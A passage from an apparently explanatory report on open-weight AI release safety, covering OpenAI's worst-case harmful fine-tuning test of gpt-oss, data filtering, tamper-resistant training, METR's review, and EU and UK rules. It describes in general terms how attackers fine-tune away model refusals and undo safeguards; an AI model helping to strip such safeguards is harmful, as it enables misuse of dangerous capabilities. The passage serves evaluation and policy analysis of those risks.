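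OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below High. Wallace and colleagues report that the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

### How the test differs from tamper resistance

A test of tamper resistance measures how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI assumed that an attacker would defeat it and measured how dangerous the model would then be. If K is a model's dangerous ability and θ its released weights, the developer's condition for release is

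max over attacks of K(attack(θ)) < K_High

The model passes only if it lacks the dangerous ability and an attacker within the assumed budget cannot add it. Its refusals do not help it pass, because the attacks remove them.

The developer can try only some of the possible attacks, so the highest score it finds may be lower than a real attacker could achieve. Better training methods or tools could also make existing copies more dangerous years after release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not try further pretraining on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

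OpenAI's filtering of the gpt-oss pretraining data seems to have had little effect on the model's biology scores. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. After the same training to stop refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two models may differ in other respects, but halving a dataset can leave most facts in place, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter discarded every document its word list flagged.

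Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology but not the other open models they compared it with, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. The comparison therefore probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it is. This strengthens the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, although Wallace and colleagues, like Tse and colleagues, warn about the combined effect of successive releases.

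METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR's table lists eight. In response, OpenAI added training data and robustness checks, but it did not publish clear criteria for rating a model High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore check how the model compares with o3, but not how close either model is to the thresholds.

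METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was wise. A nondisclosure agreement let OpenAI review and approve METR's post. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request and reports that its conclusions did not change.

A worst-case test can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but it cannot make the model safer. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High capability level if progress continues at a similar pace. They write that safe releases will then probably need new approaches, such as TAR, MLAC and Booster, which are methods meant to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

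### Developers' statements about the 2026 releases

We found no statements about testing against harmful fine-tuning, filtering out dangerous knowledge or using tamper-resistant training for these 2026 open-weight releases: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, and the open models from NVIDIA and Google. Their developers may have done such work without publicizing it. The UK AI Security Institute noted in its August 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had reported investigating data filters, but that details of their current methods and effectiveness were not public.

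Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the model as a 30-billion-parameter model for people who want to run AI on their own machines. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta trained it on the outputs of Muse Spark, a more powerful closed model, and plans to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well.

Without safeguards, Meta could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology for Muse Spark or its Muse Spark Contemplating version. It judged that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, but its assessment of Muse Spark Contemplating assumed that people would use the model through Meta's own chat service, which is not true of downloaded weights. To justify releasing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on safety grounds, Meta would need evidence that the model lacks the dangerous abilities or that its safeguards survive tampering.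 Muse Glimmer may be less of a concern because a smaller model trained on a larger model's outputs does not necessarily acquire all of the larger model's knowledge.

AI companies have acknowledged the limits of these safeguards through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) warns that an attacker can get around data filtering, unlearning and distillation by supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt or through fine-tuning.

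### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring tamper resistance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate the risks those models create. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

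Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for models with "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Under Measure 5.1, developers promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". They must also consider how they release the model, so resistance to fine-tuning should matter more when the weights are public.

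This requirement does not specify an attacker's budget, a test or a technique. The examples under Measure 5.1 include filtering training data, training a model to refuse and initially withholding the weights, but not tamper-resistant training. A developer could count such training under the last example, "other emerging safety mitigations", if it could show that the safeguard was robust enough. The code also seems to allow OpenAI's approach, since a developer may be able to show that a model's risks are acceptable even after an attacker has removed its refusals.

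Other parts of the code fit open models less well. Developers promise measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its risks become unacceptable, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The code also exempts developers from protecting a model's weights against theft if a more capable model's weights are already public, which follows the same logic as the ceiling on protection described earlier.

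Many open models fall outside these duties. The act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier estimate, pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama took roughly a fourteenth of that, and people most often remove refusals from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Even gpt-oss-120b was probably below the threshold, since its 2.1 million hours of training would amount to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed that O'Brien and colleagues measured on H100 chips.

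Several major open-weight developers have not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta, NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) or Zhipu (which makes GLM). Developers that do not sign must still comply with the EU AI Act if it covers their models, but they have to show compliance in another way.

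The UK AI Security Institute advises developers but has no AI regulations to enforce. In an August 2025 post, it rated filtering training data and giving auditors full access to a model as two of the most important measures for open weights. It called worst-case tests with harmful fine-tuning "a crucial step". It saw little protection in existing tamper-resistant training, since attackers can undo it in minutes with dozens of examples, but described better methods as a major goal for research.

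The institute presents its ratings as its researchers' best guesses. It also helped produce *Deep Ignorance* and cites that study's results to support filtering, though the later re-test made those results less certain.

No US federal guidance or state law that requires or credits tamper resistance turned up.

### The release debate

Supporters of open weights point to benefits that closed models cannot fully provide. The UK AI Security Institute calls open models "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and argues that they increase transparency, let more people look for flaws and reduce market concentration. OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially useful for health care in places where privacy or cost rules out a commercial service. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues in an essay quoted by Constellation Research that the United States and its allies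 should lead in open AI.

Critics emphasize that a mistaken release is irreversible, because stopping downloads afterward only slows a model's spread. The UK AI Security Institute discusses intermediate options, including releasing a model in stages, giving access only to vetted users and keeping high-risk models closed. These options preserve some benefits of openness, but independent researchers would have to wait for the weights or ask permission to use them.

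Part of the disagreement is about what one developer would achieve by withholding its weights. 10a Labs found that models based on Chinese ones made up 1% of new altered repositories in early 2024 and between 43% and 55% in each quarter from spring 2025. If American companies stopped releasing weights, people could still alter Chinese models. By the ceiling argument, this weakens the case for withholding a model only if that model is no better than existing open ones.

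Open models currently trail closed models by only a few months. In a 2026 study of cyber capabilities, the UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed similarly to leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Supporters of release can argue that withholding an open model delays misuse only briefly. Critics can reply that governments and companies need those months to prepare, and that the gap is shrinking.

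If open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months in biology, as earlier estimates suggest they do in general, some open models released in 2026 could have biology abilities comparable to those of ChatGPT Agent, a closed system from July 2025 that OpenAI treated as High in biology. This is speculative, because the institute measured the lag on cyber tasks and ChatGPT Agent's abilities depended partly on its tools. Worst-case fine-tuning tests like the one for gpt-oss would provide better evidence, but no published results turned up for the 2026 models.
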